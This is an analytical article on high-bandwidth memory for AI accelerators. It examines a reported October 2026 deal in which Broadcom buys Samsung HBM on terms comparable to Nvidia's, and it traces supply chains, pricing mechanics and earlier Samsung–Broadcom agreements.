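# Broadcom's reported agreement to buy Samsung memory on terms comparable to Nvidia's

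## How AI chips get their memory, and what Broadcom, Samsung, Nvidia and Google each do

Broadcom is an American chip company that helps Google develop and produce the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), the chip Google uses to train and run its AI models. Broadcom also buys much of the memory that goes into TPUs. In October 2026, news outlets reported that it had agreed to pay Samsung Electronics, the South Korean memory maker, about what Nvidia pays for comparable memory. Nvidia sells more AI chips and buys more of this memory than any other company, so the outlets took the agreement as a sign that TPUs would soon sell in large volume against Nvidia's products. Whether that follows depends largely on who ultimately pays for the memory, which is not obvious.

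The memory in the reported agreement is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It is a vertical stack of DRAM chips, the kind computers use as ordinary working memory, placed right beside the processor.

### Why an accelerator needs HBM

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a TPU or an Nvidia GPU. A language model running on one produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the cycle. The chip reads the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from HBM, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. It computes the next token, adds an entry to the record, and starts again. Each round involves little arithmetic, about two operations per byte of weights read, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

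Google's TPU 8i can do arithmetic much faster than its memory can supply data. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 288 gigabytes of HBM, a bandwidth of 8,601 gigabytes a second and a peak of 10.1 quadrillion four-bit operations a second. Reading the whole memory once takes about a thirtieth of a second. A model that filled the memory and used every weight at every step could therefore give a single user at most 30 tokens a second, and at two operations per byte it would use about 0.2 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators recover much of the unused capacity by batching, or reading the weights once and applying them to many users' requests, but the chip must still read each user's conversation record separately. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language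 Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

HBM is fast because it has a great many connections, although each one is not especially fast. In the stacks that Patel and colleagues describe, eight or twelve DRAM chips sit on top of a base die, the logic chip that connects the memory to the processor. Vertical conductors called through-silicon vias carry power and signals through the stack. More than 1,000 wires link each stack to the processor. No circuit board can hold wiring that dense, so the stack and processor share an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The best-known process for this is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The stacks have to sit against the processor's edge, and only two of its four edges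 are free because the other two carry connections to the outside. Designers therefore add capacity by making the stacks taller.

The two generations of HBM that matter here are HBM3E and its successor, HBM4. The main change is a wider interface, which goes from 1,024 bits to 2,048. The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, allows 8 gigabits a second on each connection, or about 2 terabytes a second per stack. HBM3E reaches 9.8 gigabits a second per connection in Ma and Patterson's table, but its narrower interface gives it only 1.25 terabytes a second per stack. The HBM4 standard also allows 4 to 16 DRAM chips and up to 64 gigabytes in a stack. The common 36-gigabyte version uses twelve chips of 24 gigabits each.

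The base die also changed between HBM3E and HBM4. According to *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, the HBM3E base die merely passes signals through, while Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix turned to contract chip factories for HBM4 base dies that contain their own logic. This makes customer-specific versions possible. Schilling reported in *Für NVHBM* (October 2026) that Samsung was to become a TSMC customer for NVHBM, Nvidia's own variant.

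So two companies can both buy "HBM4" and get different goods, which means any claim that they pay the same price has to specify the product. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that Nvidia had raised its requirement for Rubin, its 2026 generation of GPUs, to more than 11 gigabits a second per connection, well above the standard's 8. Google's eighth-generation TPUs still use HBM3E, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google's own figures are consistent with that, since 8,601 gigabytes a second across eight 36-gigabyte stacks is 1,075 per stack, comfortably within HBM3E's range.

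### Why supply grows slowly

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Raghu Sreeramaneni, a memory designer at the American maker Micron, said that HBM needs roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5, the standard memory of PCs and servers, for the same capacity. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips.) Sreeramaneni added that the ratio gets worse with each generation, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. HBM needs the extra area because of its bandwidth. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, blocks of memory that work in parallel, where a DDR5 chip has 32. All of them need data paths and power, and the vias take up more area. A maker that wants another gigabyte of HBM from its existing factories gives up about three gigabytes of DDR5, which was also scarce in 2026.

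Converting a production line also takes special equipment, and Patel and colleagues name the tools for making through-silicon vias as the main bottleneck. Stacking the chips then causes further losses. In their simplified model, if 99 percent of the bonds between layers succeed, 92 percent of eight-chip stacks work. The same calculation gives about 89 percent for twelve chips and 85 percent for sixteen. Real losses are worse because small flaws that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

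SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the business. Samsung and SK hynix both said in 2026 that they could not meet demand, and SK hynix said that requests for the next three years already far exceeded its capacity, as Digital Today reported. A shortage of capacity for packaging, the step that joins the memory stacks to the processor, has also repeatedly limited the output of accelerators, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

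Buyers also can't switch freely to whichever maker has stock, because each buyer first tests each product for use with its own chip, a process called qualification. Success with one customer helps a memory maker's reputation but does not qualify its memory for another customer's chip. For Nvidia and HBM4, according to TrendForce (2025), relaying the Korean newspaper SeDaily, the memory makers first supply free prototypes. They supply paid final samples once performance comes close to Nvidia's specification. Quality qualification follows, with volumes and prices due to be settled at about the same time. Samsung and SK hynix had both reached the paid-sample stage by December 2025. Broadcom runs its own tests for the TPU. Samsung's HBM4 beat Broadcom's initial performance targets, according to a Chosun Biz report that TrendForce's *Samsung HBM4 Reportedly Beats Expectations in Broadcom Test*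 (2025) summarizes.

### From Google's design to the data center

Google decides the architecture of a TPU, including what the arithmetic units do, how much memory they get, and how thousands of chips connect. Broadcom turns that architecture into a design a factory can produce and adds circuits of its own. On the September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, listed high-speed links between chips, the integration of HBM, and advanced packaging among the company's contributions. Tan was explaining to investors why Google would not leave, so the list is partly a sales pitch, but Broadcom's role is well established. Jon Peddie Research dates the partnership to the beginning of the TPU program.

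TSMC then manufactures the silicon, and other companies supply the memory. Samsung's share reaches Google through Broadcom, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025). SK hynix also supplies Broadcom. Once the processor and memory stacks are packaged together, the finished chips go into racks with networking equipment. Most of these racks go into Google's own data centers, though Google has begun to sell TPUs to others. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator dated April 6, discloses a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs and a second agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031", but includes no prices.

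Google has also started to divide the work. Its eighth generation comes in two versions, the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, handles one of them. Accounts differ on which. Heise online reported that Broadcom handles the 8t and MediaTek the 8i. Tan told investors the opposite, that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, and Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) also assigns the 8t to MediaTek. Tan's account is more likely to be right, since Broadcom presumably knows which chip it ships.

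Google gets the memory for the two versions in different ways. For the Broadcom version, Counterpoint Research estimates that Broadcom buys the HBM and charges Google 15 to 20 percent more than it paid. For the 8t, Google designs the main processor die, MediaTek supplies the die that handles input and output, and Google buys the HBM itself. Counterpoint's analysts think Google made the change mainly to avoid the markup. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon, which has its own accelerators, already bought HBM directly in 2025, also to save money.

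The markup is an outside estimate, but it is compatible with Broadcom's accounts. On the September call, finance chief Amie Thuener told investors that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, would fall to about 73 percent from 78 a year earlier. Thuener attributed the fall to accelerators making up more of Broadcom's sales and to each containing more memory. A summary of the call for the last quarter of fiscal 2025, in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, describes HBM as a "pass-through", a cost that Broadcom bills on to the customer. Memory would lower the average margin whether Broadcom billed it at cost or added a markup of 15 to 20 percent, because even that markup leaves a gross margin of only 13 to 17 percent on the memory, against about 67 percent for Broadcom's chip business as a whole.

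Broadcom pays Samsung, and Google pays Broadcom. Evertiq's *Samsung, Broadcom expand collaboration across memory, foundry tech* (2026) reported that Broadcom was Samsung's partner when Samsung announced plans in July 2026 to supply HBM for next-generation accelerators. The research group Epoch AI, however, counts the HBM in TPUs as Google's consumption because Google designs the chips. Treating either company as the customer is reasonable, depending on the purpose. A lower price from Samsung would first reduce Broadcom's costs, and Google's share of the savings would depend on terms that neither company has disclosed. If Broadcom's markup really is a fixed percentage, a cheaper stack would reduce its profit on that stack, and it would have to sell more chips to gain.

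Nvidia's arrangement is simpler because it designs its own accelerators, buys the memory for them and sells them under its own name. It also arranges its supply directly, and TrendForce reported that it announced a multi-year memory agreement with SK hynix in July 2026. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) observe in *TPUv7* that Google pays Broadcom a large margin, but one far below what Nvidia earns on its GPUs and on the processors, switches and cabling it sells with them. When a company rents a Broadcom-made TPU from Google, both Broadcom and Google may have added to the price of the memory. Even if Broadcom and Nvidia paid Samsung the same price, that alone would not make the memory equally expensive for the final customer.

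### How makers and buyers set the price

Large buyers of ordinary DRAM negotiate a contract price for a set period and volume, while buyers who need memory immediately pay a spot price that changes from day to day. Standard DDR5 modules can be sold either way because one maker's module can replace another's. HBM is poorly suited to a spot market, since a stack qualified for one processor has few other buyers. Ordinary DRAM prices still affect HBM prices because they determine what a maker could earn by using its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead.

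HBM buyers have usually negotiated once a year, for a particular product and volume. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported in November 2025, for example, that Nvidia had settled its 2026 HBM4 supply with SK hynix and invited Samsung to talks only a week later. Samsung was pressing for the same price per stack as SK hynix, according to the paper. The October 2026 report concerns parity between buyers rather than sellers, with Broadcom reportedly agreeing to buy Samsung memory on terms comparable to Nvidia's.

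A yearly price protects the buyer when the market rises, and in 2026 it rose very fast. Tom's Hardware reports that DRAM contract prices rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter and a further 58 to 63 percent in the second, roughly tripling in six months. HBM makers, tied to annual prices, could not raise theirs to match, and HBM became less profitable than some ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce's analysis in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. If HBM needs three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for at least three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before any of the extra costs of stacking. Tom's Hardware puts the actual price ratio at about five. If it was five at the start of the year and HBM prices then stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 1.6 by the end of June, well below the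 three needed to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer.

Some makers and customers have moved to longer agreements. Wccftech's *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight* took this as a hint that sellers expected prices to stop rising, since they would otherwise have little reason to lock prices in. That is speculative, and a maker might also give up some future gain in return for guaranteed sales. A long agreement also need not fix the price of HBM. According to a ZDNet report that TrendForce cites, Micron's multi-year contracts contain binding volumes, a price cap and a price floor, but leave next-generation products, including HBM, to separate negotiation.

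TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) reported that talks over 2027 contracts had stalled by June 2026 because suppliers wanted price increases large enough to make a wafer of HBM worth as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that the talks were still stalled in mid-August, with Samsung and Micron holding out for steeper increases.

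## The October 2026 report of equal memory prices

It is unclear which outlet first published the October report, on what day, and whether the information came from inside Samsung or Broadcom, from an investment bank or from a less direct source. It is also unclear which products, years and volume the reported agreement covers, and whether Broadcom, Samsung, Google or Nvidia commented. Samsung's public statements that month support only part of the report.

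### What Samsung confirmed in October

The report most likely concerns a contract for 2027, because memory makers finished setting that year's prices in October. On October 2, the Korean Maeil Business Newspaper reported that talks over 2027 volumes were mostly complete and that price talks would end within the month (董, *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权*). On October 29, Samsung told investors that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and that major customers kept asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, iNews24). SK hynix had said a day earlier that it too had agreed on 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

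If Broadcom is buying HBM from Samsung in 2027, the two companies had very probably settled on a price by the end of October. 권's account of the call does not mention Broadcom or compare what different customers pay, so it doesn't show whether that price matches Nvidia's. According to the same account, HBM4 brought in 60 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, and HBM4E is due to enter mass production in the first half of 2027, so a contract for that year could cover either generation or both.

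Unconfirmed news of this relationship warrants some caution. In December 2025, while Hock Tan was visiting South Korea, DIGITIMES reported that Samsung's HBM4 had obtained certification for Google's TPU. Samsung then contacted the paper to deny it and declined to give details. Chosun Biz had reported on Broadcom's tests days earlier. Good test results are easy to confuse with a completed certification, and "comparable prices" could be a similar mistake, for example a misreading of an agreement to use the same pricing formula.

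### What "comparable terms" could mean

The simplest reading is that Broadcom would pay the same price as Nvidia for the same memory. Sellers and analysts often quote HBM prices per gigabit, and a 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits. In October, Samsung was quoting its major customers a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range per gigabit for 2027 HBM4, according to 董's summary of the Maeil report. At $4.50 per gigabit, a stack would cost about $1,300. The same capacity of HBM3E would cost about $430 at the October price of roughly $1.50 per gigabit.

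Reported prices varied even within HBM4. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, told an audience at the Korea Exchange on October 6 that Samsung's HBM4 contracts were priced from around $4 to the high $4s per gigabit (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). The difference between $4.00 and $4.80 adds up to $230 on a 36-gigabyte stack. The figures came from talks still in progress, and neither Samsung nor SK hynix had confirmed them. The range could reflect real differences between customers, or only differences between the analyst's sources. Two customers paying the same price is newsworthy only if Samsung's prices do vary by customer.

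Samsung's HBM4 runs steadily at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection, fast enough for Nvidia's Rubin, and 董 describes a strategy of charging extra for that speed. A company whose chip could use slower memory would normally hope to pay less. If Broadcom is paying Nvidia's price, it is either buying the fast grade too or has failed to get a discount for a slower one.

The comparison is even harder for HBM4E. Samsung has reportedly agreed, at Nvidia's request, to use base dies made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process instead of its own for Nvidia's NVHBM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*). A Broadcom stack with a Samsung base die and an Nvidia stack with a TSMC base die could have the same price but differ in performance and in production cost to Samsung.

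"Terms" can also cover more than price, including how long the supply lasts. In the December 2025 talks, Tan asked Samsung for HBM4 through 2028 and Samsung confirmed only 2026, leaving the rest for later, according to industry insiders cited by SamMobile (2025). Terms can also set who pays in advance. SK hynix said on its October call that its long-term contracts include deposits and other measures to ensure that customers buy, as 박 reported. A contract may also set which customers are supplied first in a shortage, which matters when a supplier has sold its whole output and has little room to increase it. And it may allow the price to move, as Micron's multi-year contracts do within a cap and a floor.

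A made-up example shows how much these can matter. Two buyers each order a million HBM4 stacks for 2027 at $1,300 a stack. The first pays on delivery and is guaranteed the full million. The second pays a fifth of the price a year in advance, and its supplier may deliver up to 10 percent less if production falls short. At an interest rate of 10 percent, paying early costs the second buyer about $26 a stack, which is tolerable. A shortfall would do far more harm. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, 100,000 missing stacks would leave 12,500 accelerators unfinished, and the buyer may find no other qualified stacks to replace them. A newspaper report that the two buyers were paying the same price would be correct but would omit these differences.

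Even if Broadcom and Nvidia paid Samsung the same prices, their average memory prices could still differ, because both also buy from SK hynix. According to Kwon's report on Son's talk, SK hynix's price for some HBM4 had risen only to the low $3s. The company that bought a larger share of its memory at that lower price would pay less on average.

### Did parity lower Broadcom's price or raise it?

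Broadcom's price in dollars almost certainly rose. TrendForce's October forecast, which 권 cites, puts the average HBM price at $3.84 per gigabit in 2027, up 121 percent from $1.74 in 2026. Some of that increase comes from the shift toward newer, more expensive generations, but the forecast also has HBM3E rising, to between $2.30 and $2.50. A large buyer was unlikely to avoid an increase of that size by negotiating well.

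The available evidence doesn't show whether Broadcom previously paid more or less than Nvidia, so it is unclear whether equal terms improved its position relative to Nvidia. If the biggest buyer gets the lowest price, as is usually assumed, Broadcom would have been paying more, and parity would be a concession from Samsung. A Korean report relayed by TrendForce in December 2025 hints at the opposite. According to that report, Samsung was offering memory for TPUs in larger volumes and at lower prices than SK hynix. This compares sellers, so it cannot show that Broadcom paid less than Nvidia. But if Samsung was discounting to win TPU business in 2025, it had good reason to stop in 2026, when it had more orders than it could fill.

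Headlines about "Nvidia's price" would fit whether parity saved Broadcom money or cost it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia paid $2.00 per gigabit in 2026 and $4.50 in 2027. If Broadcom used to pay 10 percent more than Nvidia, parity saved it 45 cents a gigabit compared with keeping that gap, although its price still roughly doubled, from $2.20 to $4.50. If it used to pay 10 percent less, parity cost it an extra 45 cents a gigabit, and its price rose to two and a half times the old one, from $1.80 to $4.50.

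Nvidia's price also does not guarantee a good deal in this market. In August, Fortune (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the prices of Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027 would rise by amounts that depended partly on how much memory they contained. The article treated this as evidence of the memory makers' leverage, since even the dominant company in AI chips could not keep its prices steady by absorbing the cost. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

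### From equal prices to large TPU sales

The coverage's inference depends on several steps. Nvidia gets good terms because it buys more HBM than anyone else, and Samsung would give the same terms only to a buyer with orders on a similar scale. Most of the accelerators Broadcom supplies are TPUs, so Broadcom must expect to ship many of them. Google will not need them all, so many will be left for companies that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

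The argument is much weaker when the seller has no spare output than in an ordinary market, where it would be fairly strong because sellers cut prices to win big orders. By late October Samsung had sold its 2027 HBM and still had customers asking for more, so it could sell someone else any stack Broadcom declined. A very large customer is still somewhat attractive, because it can commit years ahead and one qualification then covers a lot of memory, but Samsung had little need to offer a discount for volume.

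"A similar scale" may also be true only of purchases from Samsung. According to SamMobile's December 2025 account, half of Samsung's HBM4 was to go to Broadcom and the rest to Nvidia. That would make Broadcom Nvidia's equal as a customer of Samsung, and Samsung might well treat it as one. But Nvidia also buys a great deal of memory from other suppliers. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would still account for the largest share of HBM demand in 2027, followed by Broadcom. One Nvidia product, Rubin Ultra, was to carry a terabyte per GPU. Nvidia could therefore ship far more accelerators than Broadcom even if both paid Samsung the same prices.

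TPU volumes are growing quickly, and there is better evidence for that than memory prices. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis describes a huge increase in TPU shipments in 2026, driven by Google and by outside buyers such as the AI company Anthropic. 박 (2026) reported in September, in *"삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥"*, that Broadcom expects its revenue from AI chips to reach about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. That revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest quarter, with 73 percent coming from custom AI chips. Anyone following Broadcom therefore knew before October that it would need a great deal of memory. The price report added no reason to think the growth would come at Nvidia's expense, because a price alone doesn't show who will end up with the chips, and Google could put all of them in its own data centers.

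Broadcom's memory purchases also track TPU production less closely than they once did, because the MediaTek version could sell in large numbers without adding to Broadcom's order.

### Other reasons for equal prices

The simplest alternative, and the one that assumes least about Broadcom, is that Samsung was charging all buyers about the same. In a shortage, a seller can set a price and wait for buyers to accept it. The Maeil report of a quote to "major customers" and Samsung's remark about reaching its target prices are both consistent with this. SK hynix finished its talks at the same time and said its prices reflected the higher value of HBM4, which suggests that prices were moving across the whole market. If so, other buyers of Samsung HBM, including ones much smaller than Broadcom, should be paying similar prices for similar grades. Amazon buys its own HBM, so its prices would be a good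 test if they became public. Son's range of $4 to the high $4s is some evidence against a single list price, but differences in speed grade or signing date could produce that spread without preferential pricing for large buyers.

The October agreement may also have carried out a plan the companies had already announced. In July Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding worth more than $200 billion through 2030. It covers HBM4, HBM4E and chip manufacturing, and is a statement of intent, not a binding contract, according to The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom*. The companies still had to agree on orders and prices, and the annual HBM talks were an obvious occasion to settle the first ones. If they did so, the October terms would probably run for more than a year, or at least refer to later years. The terms might also link memory prices to Broadcom's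 manufacturing orders, since Samsung could accept less for each stack if Broadcom also helped to fill its factories.

That trade is probably limited in size, however. JPMorgan expects memory to make up 90 to 95 percent of what Broadcom buys from Samsung over the five years, according to *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'* (박, 2026). If the total came to $200 billion, manufacturing would be worth $10 billion to $20 billion, and a 10 percent discount on the memory would cost Samsung about as much as all the manufacturing orders were worth. Samsung could therefore afford only a small discount in exchange for those orders. And if the October agreement merely carried out the July one, investors learned nothing new from it about demand for TPUs.

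Finally, some of the memory may not be for TPUs. Broadcom also designs custom chips for Meta and others, and SemiAnalysis attributed the growth in Broadcom's HBM demand to Meta's MTIA accelerator as well as to the TPU. In the forecast that 박 reports, Citi expects $90.3 billion of Broadcom's $116 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027 to come from Google and companies that develop large language models, leaving about 22 percent for everyone else. The $90.3 billion may also include chips other than TPUs, because language-model companies can buy TPUs, as Anthropic does, or have Broadcom help design their own chips, as OpenAI has.

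If the new memory were mainly for these customers, Broadcom's HBM purchases would grow faster than TPU shipments, and Samsung's stacks would be undergoing qualification for chips other than Google's. Citi's split makes it unlikely that they account for most of the order, but their share could still be large enough that an estimate of TPU numbers based directly on Broadcom's memory purchases would be too high.

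## Broadcom's earlier memory agreements with Samsung

Broadcom was already buying Samsung memory for Google's TPUs in 2025, when Samsung had too few HBM customers and cut its price to win more. By July 2026, when the two companies signed a memorandum valued at more than $200 billion, memory was so scarce that Samsung had little reason to offer a discount. Most public information about the 2025 supply comes from Korean newspapers citing unnamed industry sources, often relayed by English-language sites, and Samsung has denied some of it. The evidence for the July memorandum is stronger because it includes a public statement, though a vaguely worded one.

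### Memory for Google's TPUs in 2025

In the first half of 2025, SK hynix supplied most of the HBM that Broadcom ordered for Google, according to the Hankyung report that TrendForce relayed. Samsung fixed a heat problem in its HBM3E by redesigning the DRAM chips in the stack. Its shipments then rose enough in the second half that it ended the year with more than 60 percent of Google's supply.

Chosun Biz reported a more even split the same week. It cited industry estimates, also relayed by TrendForce, that the two Korean makers supplied Google with similar volumes in 2025, and some analysts gave Samsung a small lead. Hankyung's figure of 60 percent for the year would require a very sharp rise in Samsung's share. If Samsung supplied 40 percent in the first half and Google's chips used the same amount of memory in both halves, Samsung would have needed 80 percent of the second half to reach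 60 for the year. If the second half was twice as large, it would have needed 70 percent. That could have happened, but it is safer to conclude that Samsung caught up with SK hynix during the year, which both newspapers' accounts support.

Samsung offered Broadcom larger volumes at lower prices than SK hynix, according to Chosun Biz, and its memory passed quality tests without major problems. A discount made sense because Samsung's HBM3E did not clear Nvidia's qualification until late September 2025. Nvidia, the largest buyer, would therefore not accept it for most of the year, and Broadcom was the obvious alternative. SK hynix, whose main customer was Nvidia, indicated to Hankyung that it would find it hard to raise volumes for Google quickly. Micron had only about a third of its Korean rivals' HBM wafer capacity, according to Yonhap, and little of that was free for makers of custom chips.

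Broadcom therefore had only one supplier with much memory to spare. This would normally weaken a buyer's position, but Broadcom got a lower price because Samsung was short of customers. The size of the discount is not public.

### The HBM4 test and the December talks

Samsung's HBM4 combined a newer generation of DRAM with a base die made on its own 4-nanometer process, and at the end of 2025 it reportedly performed best in Broadcom's tests. SamMobile (2025), citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reported on December 30 that it ran at 11 gigabits a second per connection, faster than the HBM4 from SK hynix and Micron, and handled heat best. A day later, the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics HBM4 Passes Broadcom Validation* put the speed in the mid-11 gigabit range. The two accounts may well rest on the same sources, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

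Broadcom put the memory through a system-in-package test, in which engineers join the AI chip and the HBM in one package and measure speed, stability and heat under conditions close to actual use. The Asia Business Daily described this as essentially the last check before mass production. If so, reports earlier in December that the memory had already qualified were premature, including Fan and Chen's *Broadcom CEO visits South Korea*, which Samsung denied.

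A stack with 2,048 connections running at 11.5 gigabits a second each delivers about 2.9 terabytes a second. That is less than the 3.3 terabytes a second Samsung gave for its HBM4 at a chip-design conference (almost 13 gigabits a second per connection), but well above the 2 terabytes a second in the JEDEC standard.

The supply talks took place between the first and last test reports. Hock Tan reportedly met Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, and asked for HBM4 through 2028, but Samsung would confirm supply only for 2026. SamMobile published the account in English on December 5, attributing it to a report from South Korea. That report probably came from the Asia Business Daily, which SamMobile credited for an image.

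Samsung told SamMobile that the information was "based on speculation and rumors" and "not factual". It did not specify whether it disputed the meeting, Tan's request or the one-year commitment. A company may also want to deny an accurate leak during negotiations. But the article contained at least one apparent error. It said that Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, uses HBM4, while an expert quoted by Chosun Biz said it uses HBM3E. The details of the talks remain unconfirmed.

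They are commercially plausible, though. A seller who expects prices to rise has good reason not to commit three years of output. TrendForce's forecast rise in HBM3E prices between October 2026 and 2027 comes to $230 to $290 per 36-gigabyte stack. If Samsung had promised in 2025 to keep selling at the old price, it would have given up that amount on every stack it delivered in 2027. Tan may have asked only for a guaranteed volume and left the price open. Even then, a one-year commitment left Samsung free to sell its later output to Nvidia or use the wafers for ordinary DRAM.

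Broadcom kept seeking longer-term memory supply, including from companies other than Samsung. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK hynix, met Tan at Broadcom's headquarters on February 6, 2026. According to SK hynix, the two discussed the medium- and long-term memory market and supply strategies, and the companies reviewed their existing cooperation on HBM. A month later, Tan told investors that Broadcom had secured its memory supply until the end of 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *Broadcom sees the surge in demand for AI as a long-term trend* (2026), a short summary of the call. If the summary is accurate, Broadcom had by March the longer-term supply that Tan reportedly sought in December. But Tan was describing Broadcom's total supply, so his remark does not show that Samsung had changed its mind.

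### What became of the forecasts for 2026

The most specific forecast came from Chosun Biz's expert, who expected Google's eighth-generation TPU to move to HBM4. The Asia Business Daily took the December test as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 was ready for that chip, but Google kept HBM3E. Broadcom may have been testing memory for a later TPU, or Google may have changed its plans, but neither company has explained.

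Most of the memory Samsung supplied for TPUs in 2026 was probably the older kind, HBM3E. In September, Tan told investors that Broadcom would speed up shipments of Ironwood to Anthropic and begin high-volume shipments of the 8i to Google in the following quarter, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Both chips use HBM3E.

This casts doubt on another claim from December, that half of Samsung's HBM4 would go to Broadcom. Samsung began mass shipments of HBM4 on February 12, and by late June its HBM4 revenue had passed $1 billion, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Seizes Early Lead in HBM4 Revenue 'Billion-Dollar Milestone'* (2026). But *HBM 본궤도 오르고 장기계약 탄탄… 年 영업익 370조 넘본다* (박 and 박, 2026) connected the growth with Nvidia, whose Vera Rubin systems use the memory. Broadcom may have bought some HBM4 for chips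 it develops with Meta or OpenAI, but without the TPU, its share is unlikely to have come near half.

The volume forecasts may have been more accurate. Chosun Biz expected Samsung to supply Google with more than twice as much HBM in 2026 as in 2025, while SamMobile's article predicted three times as much. Samsung has published no figure for TPUs, but its overall HBM plans allow a rough check. In March 2026, Sangjun Hwang, Samsung's head of memory development, met reporters at Nvidia's developer conference. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*, Samsung had decided to more than triple its HBM production that year, with HBM4 making up over half of the increase.

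If Samsung's 2025 output is set at 100 units, nearly all of it HBM3E or older, then exactly tripling it added 200 units, at least 100 of them HBM4. That left at most 200 units of the older memory, twice the 2025 amount. Samsung could then have doubled its supply for TPUs without taking HBM3E from other customers, but tripling it would have meant giving them a smaller share. Since output was said to "more than triple," the actual limits could be somewhat higher, though probably not enough to make the higher forecast the more likely one.

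Taller stacks would also have reduced the number of stacks needed. Samsung's HBM3E for the 2025 TPUs came mainly in stacks of eight chips, which hold 24 gigabytes if each chip holds 24 gigabits. If the 8i uses twelve-chip stacks of 36 gigabytes, each holds 50% more. Doubling the total gigabytes would then take only a third more stacks.

Hankyung's prediction that Samsung would remain Google's main supplier is harder to check. Counterpoint Research put Samsung at 32 percent of all HBM shipments in 2026, against 47 percent for SK hynix, and expected Samsung to lead by 40 percent to 39 in 2027, according to 권. Samsung could have trailed SK hynix overall and still supplied more of the memory for Google's TPUs, because so much of SK hynix's memory went to Nvidia.

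### The July 2026 memorandum

Samsung and Broadcom signed their memorandum of understanding in San Francisco on July 24, 2026, at an AI summit held during a visit by the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung. Nvidia hosted the event, according to *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026). Tan attended for Broadcom, and Han Jin-man attended for Samsung. Han runs Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies.

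In its newsroom announcement, Samsung (2026) said that it and Broadcom "plan to pursue a strategic collaboration" to supply Broadcom's next AI accelerators with memory products including HBM. In manufacturing, the companies will focus on Samsung's processes at 2 nanometers and below. They expect to extend the work to advanced packaging, in which Samsung would join several chips in one unit. The full text also appears in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies*.

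The announcement words the value even more loosely, saying the companies "expect the collaboration to be estimated at more than $200 billion" through 2030. It contains no prices, quantities or delivery dates, and no penalty if either side buys or supplies less. It doesn't mention Google or the TPU, and it refers to HBM without giving a generation. Korean coverage, including *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력* (조, 2026), mentions HBM4 and HBM4E.

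조 also thought Samsung would probably make Broadcom's next AI chips at its Pyeongtaek site. The announcement doesn't go that far. It names only wireless communications chips as products for the 2-nanometer processes, and mentions AI chips in connection with packaging. It does not commit Broadcom to moving TPU manufacturing from TSMC to Samsung, and Samsung can supply memory for TPUs regardless of who makes the processors.

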